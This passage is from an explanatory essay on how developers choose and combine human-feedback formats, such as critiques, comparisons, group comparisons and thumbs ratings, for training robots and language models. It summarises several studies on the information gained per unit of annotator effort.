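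How much the developer learns from critiques also depends on the interpreter's reliability. If the user states her goal in 182.5 seconds and the interpreter mistakes it for a different goal 20% of the time, the developer gains 0.32 bits a minute, less than from comparisons at any β in the table. With an interpreter that never made a mistake, the developer would gain 0.66 bits a minute, more than from either of the other formats. Critiques give more information per minute than even the most reliable comparisons once the interpreter's error rate falls below about 8%, so they become more useful as language models get better at understanding them.

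The chance of an answer matters most when the request itself is a burden. Suppose an assistant can interrupt the tenant only once a day without annoying her. She would answer a comparison 60% of the time but write a demonstration only 5% of the time. Even at β = 10, the comparison then provides 0.30 bits per interruption on average and the demonstration 0.10. If interruptions don't bother her and only the time she spends answering counts, refusals use none of it, so the chance of an answer cancels out and the table applies again.

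These figures assume that the user has the same β in both formats, and they apply only to the first answer. After one comparison, the developer should recalculate the value of each format, because the next answer may provide less information. The rule also treats every bit as equally useful, although learning that the tenant needs deadlines helps her more than learning which greeting she likes.

### Algorithms that choose the format

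Robotics researchers have built systems that make this calculation before each request. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much a robot would learn from possible questions in several formats, including demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, and chooses the most informative one. A developer can assign each format a penalty so that the robot uses tiring ones less often. The paper reports that the system performed robustly across tasks compared with leading alternatives. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2024) also found that robots learned faster and more robustly when they could choose among demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and simple approval or disapproval.

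Such a system needs a way to weigh information against effort. One of the methods tested in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) multiplies its measure of effort by a scale factor, which the researchers tuned, to make it comparable with what the robot would learn. The method also treats demonstrations as teaching the robot how to do a task, and questions about preferences as showing it what the person wants. A developer of a language model might similarly give demonstrations more weight early in training, when the model still has to learn how to write a summary.

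Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, include the chance of an answer. Their robot knows its main task but not which side effects people mind, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. It first groups similar situations and asks more questions about the groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It then chooses a format by the score

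Chance of an answer / (V × cost) + a bonus for formats it has rarely used

Here V measures how far the robot's predictions still differ from the feedback after training. Anand and Saisubramanian call V information gain, but in the formula as printed a larger V lowers the score. The rule therefore appears to favour formats the robot has learned well from so far, and the bonus makes the robot try the others occasionally.

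In four simulated tasks, the robot caused about as little damage as robots using other selection methods, or less. Avoiding damage meant taking longer routes. In a city where the robot could damage grass, its journeys used 49 points on average, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored the damage and 51 for one that knew all the penalties from the start.

The experiments also show that the best order of formats depends on the task. In a box-pushing task, the robot learned more from a small budget when demonstrations came before corrections, but in the vase task it was better to start with corrections. The robot could learn from relatively few corrections alone, but someone had to watch it constantly to give them.

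Anand and Saisubramanian assume the robot knows in advance how likely a person is to answer in each format and how much effort answering takes. They also assume her answers are accurate. A developer would have to estimate all of this for real users, who may be least willing to answer when they are in a hurry and the summary matters most. The results show that the calculation can work when its inputs are right, but not that a developer can get the inputs right with a reasonable amount of time, effort and money.

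### Getting more from each comparison

A developer can also keep a single format and make each answer more useful. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues had ten people with experience of reinforcement learning teach a simulated one-legged robot to hop. Each person spent 21 minutes comparing pairs of clips and 21 minutes comparing groups of clips, which they could select from a map of the robot's behaviour. If someone preferred a group of five clips to a group of three, the program recorded five pairs, with every clip in at least one.

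| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded preferences that were wrong | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Trained robot's average reward | 648 | 1,043 |
| Sessions with the better robot | 3 | 7 |

The ten participants produced 86.7% more recorded preferences with the group tool, but the sample is too small for confidence that grouping leads to better robots. Most thought the tool was more efficient but harder to use, and one of the most successful participants called it "more cognitively demanding".

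The gain seems to come from recording more preferences and from letting people choose what to compare. When Kompatscher and colleagues held the number of recorded preferences equal in tests with simulated users, groups chosen by an algorithm led to worse robots than pairs did. Groups chosen by the user led to slightly better robots than pairs, though the difference could be due to chance, and the simulated user had the advantage of knowing each clip's true reward. Comparing groups suits video better than text, because a person can take in several short clips almost at once but has to read all sixteen summaries to compare two groups of eight.

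Choosing pairs carefully can save many comparisons. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated the scoring of 100 items. Their method runs in rounds, like a chess tournament, and pairs items when it is hard to predict which will win. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while the usual method of comparing random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better.

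The saving is probably smaller in ordinary training. There are only 4,950 possible pairs of 100 items, so 17,500 random comparisons cover each pair more than three times on average. Developers usually collect a few comparisons on each of many prompts instead. The rule for choosing pairs also gives its highest score to any pair with even odds, so two items about which little is known can score the same as two known to be equally good. Comparing the second pair wastes the annotator's time. Bıyık and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier method.

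When asking people to make comparisons, Merker and colleagues told them what the robot was unsure about, such as how far to stay from a laptop. In their study of 12 people, this made the questions easier to answer, lowered the overall workload and improved what the robot learned. Choosing better questions also improved learning but did not change the workload.

These explanations can narrow people's answers too much. One participant said she didn't know how much weight to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features herself. In simulations where people considered only the named feature, robots sometimes learned quickly at first and then got worse, because the answers never showed how to trade that feature off against the rest. A developer could ask the tenant to focus on tone for a few comparisons, but should then let her judge whole summaries again.

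### When to mix ratings and comparisons

Ratings are often cheaper than comparisons, but they are poor at separating good outputs from very good ones. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, tested whether a mixture could get the best of both. They simulated the problem of finding the best few items in a pool of 10 to 160, such as job applicants or language models. Each item i has a utility θᵢ, and the chances of a thumbs up and of i beating j are

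P(thumbs up for i) = Φ(β₀(θᵢ − θ₀))

P(i beats j) = Φ(β₁(θᵢ − θⱼ))

where θ₀ is the level at which an item earns a thumbs up half the time. The function Φ comes from the bell curve and turns a difference in utility into a probability, much as the logit formula does. Each format has its own reliability, β₀ or β₁. In the main tests, a thumb cost 1 unit and was right 75% of the time, while a comparison cost 2 or 3 units and was right 85% of the time. The budget was 4 units per item, so when comparisons cost 3, it would pay for one thumb and one comparison per item.

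An algorithm chose each question for its expected value per unit of cost. It usually began by asking for thumbs-up-or-down ratings of every item, then concentrated on the promising ones, and later used comparisons to separate those near the cutoff. Goldberger and Rudi measured the loss, meaning the gap in utility between the selected items and the best possible selection. Thumbs ratings alone gave a loss 1.3 to 16 times that of the mixture of formats.

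Whether the mixture beat comparisons alone depended on the price of a comparison. At 2 units, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture. When the price rose to 3, the loss from using comparisons alone grew by 57% to 167%, while the mixture's grew by only 43% to 88%, because the algorithm could replace some comparisons with thumbs ratings. A developer who can get comparisons for less than twice the price of ratings may therefore have little reason to add a second format.

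Spending half the budget on thumbs and then switching to comparisons was a reasonable shortcut, though the fully adaptive method had a smaller loss in 22 of 24 settings, by up to 29%. The other two settings showed no clear difference. The shortcut still used earlier answers to choose each item or pair, so a developer can simplify the choice of format without choosing questions at random.

Adaptive methods have to wait for answers before choosing the next questions, which is inconvenient when annotators work in large batches. The loss was 5% to 8% larger with 32 rounds of questions than when the algorithm could adapt after every answer, and 31% to 145% larger with four rounds.

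The algorithm also needs a good estimate of people's reliability. When people were right more often than it assumed (85% of the time for thumbs and 90% for comparisons), its loss was up to 74% larger than with the correct figures. This happened because it stopped asking for ratings too early and moved on to comparing the first items that had received several thumbs up. Overestimating people's reliability did no measurable harm. Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low when β is uncertain, but they were mainly considering how to interpret answers already collected. A low guess is riskier when the algorithm also uses it to choose what to ask.

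Fageot and colleagues found that comparisons alone were slightly better than a mix of ratings and comparisons when both formats cost the same, pairs were chosen at random and every item mattered equally. Collecting ratings first and then comparisons did better than either format alone when the best items mattered most and comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings. In the most favourable case, the correlation between estimated and true scores, weighted towards the best items, was about 0.6 with either format alone and above 0.9 with both. The result hardly changed as the share of the budget spent on comparisons varied from 10% to 90%.

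That case used a budget equal to 1,000 ratings for each of 100 items, so it is weak evidence about a project that can collect only four per item. Goldberger and Rudi's budget is more realistic, and their results show that a mixture can help there too. But both studies simulate answers using formulas in which people's errors are mostly random. Real raters may give thumbs up to long answers and thumbs down to short ones. Most comparisons would then be between long answers, and an excellent short summary of the landlord's letter might never be compared.
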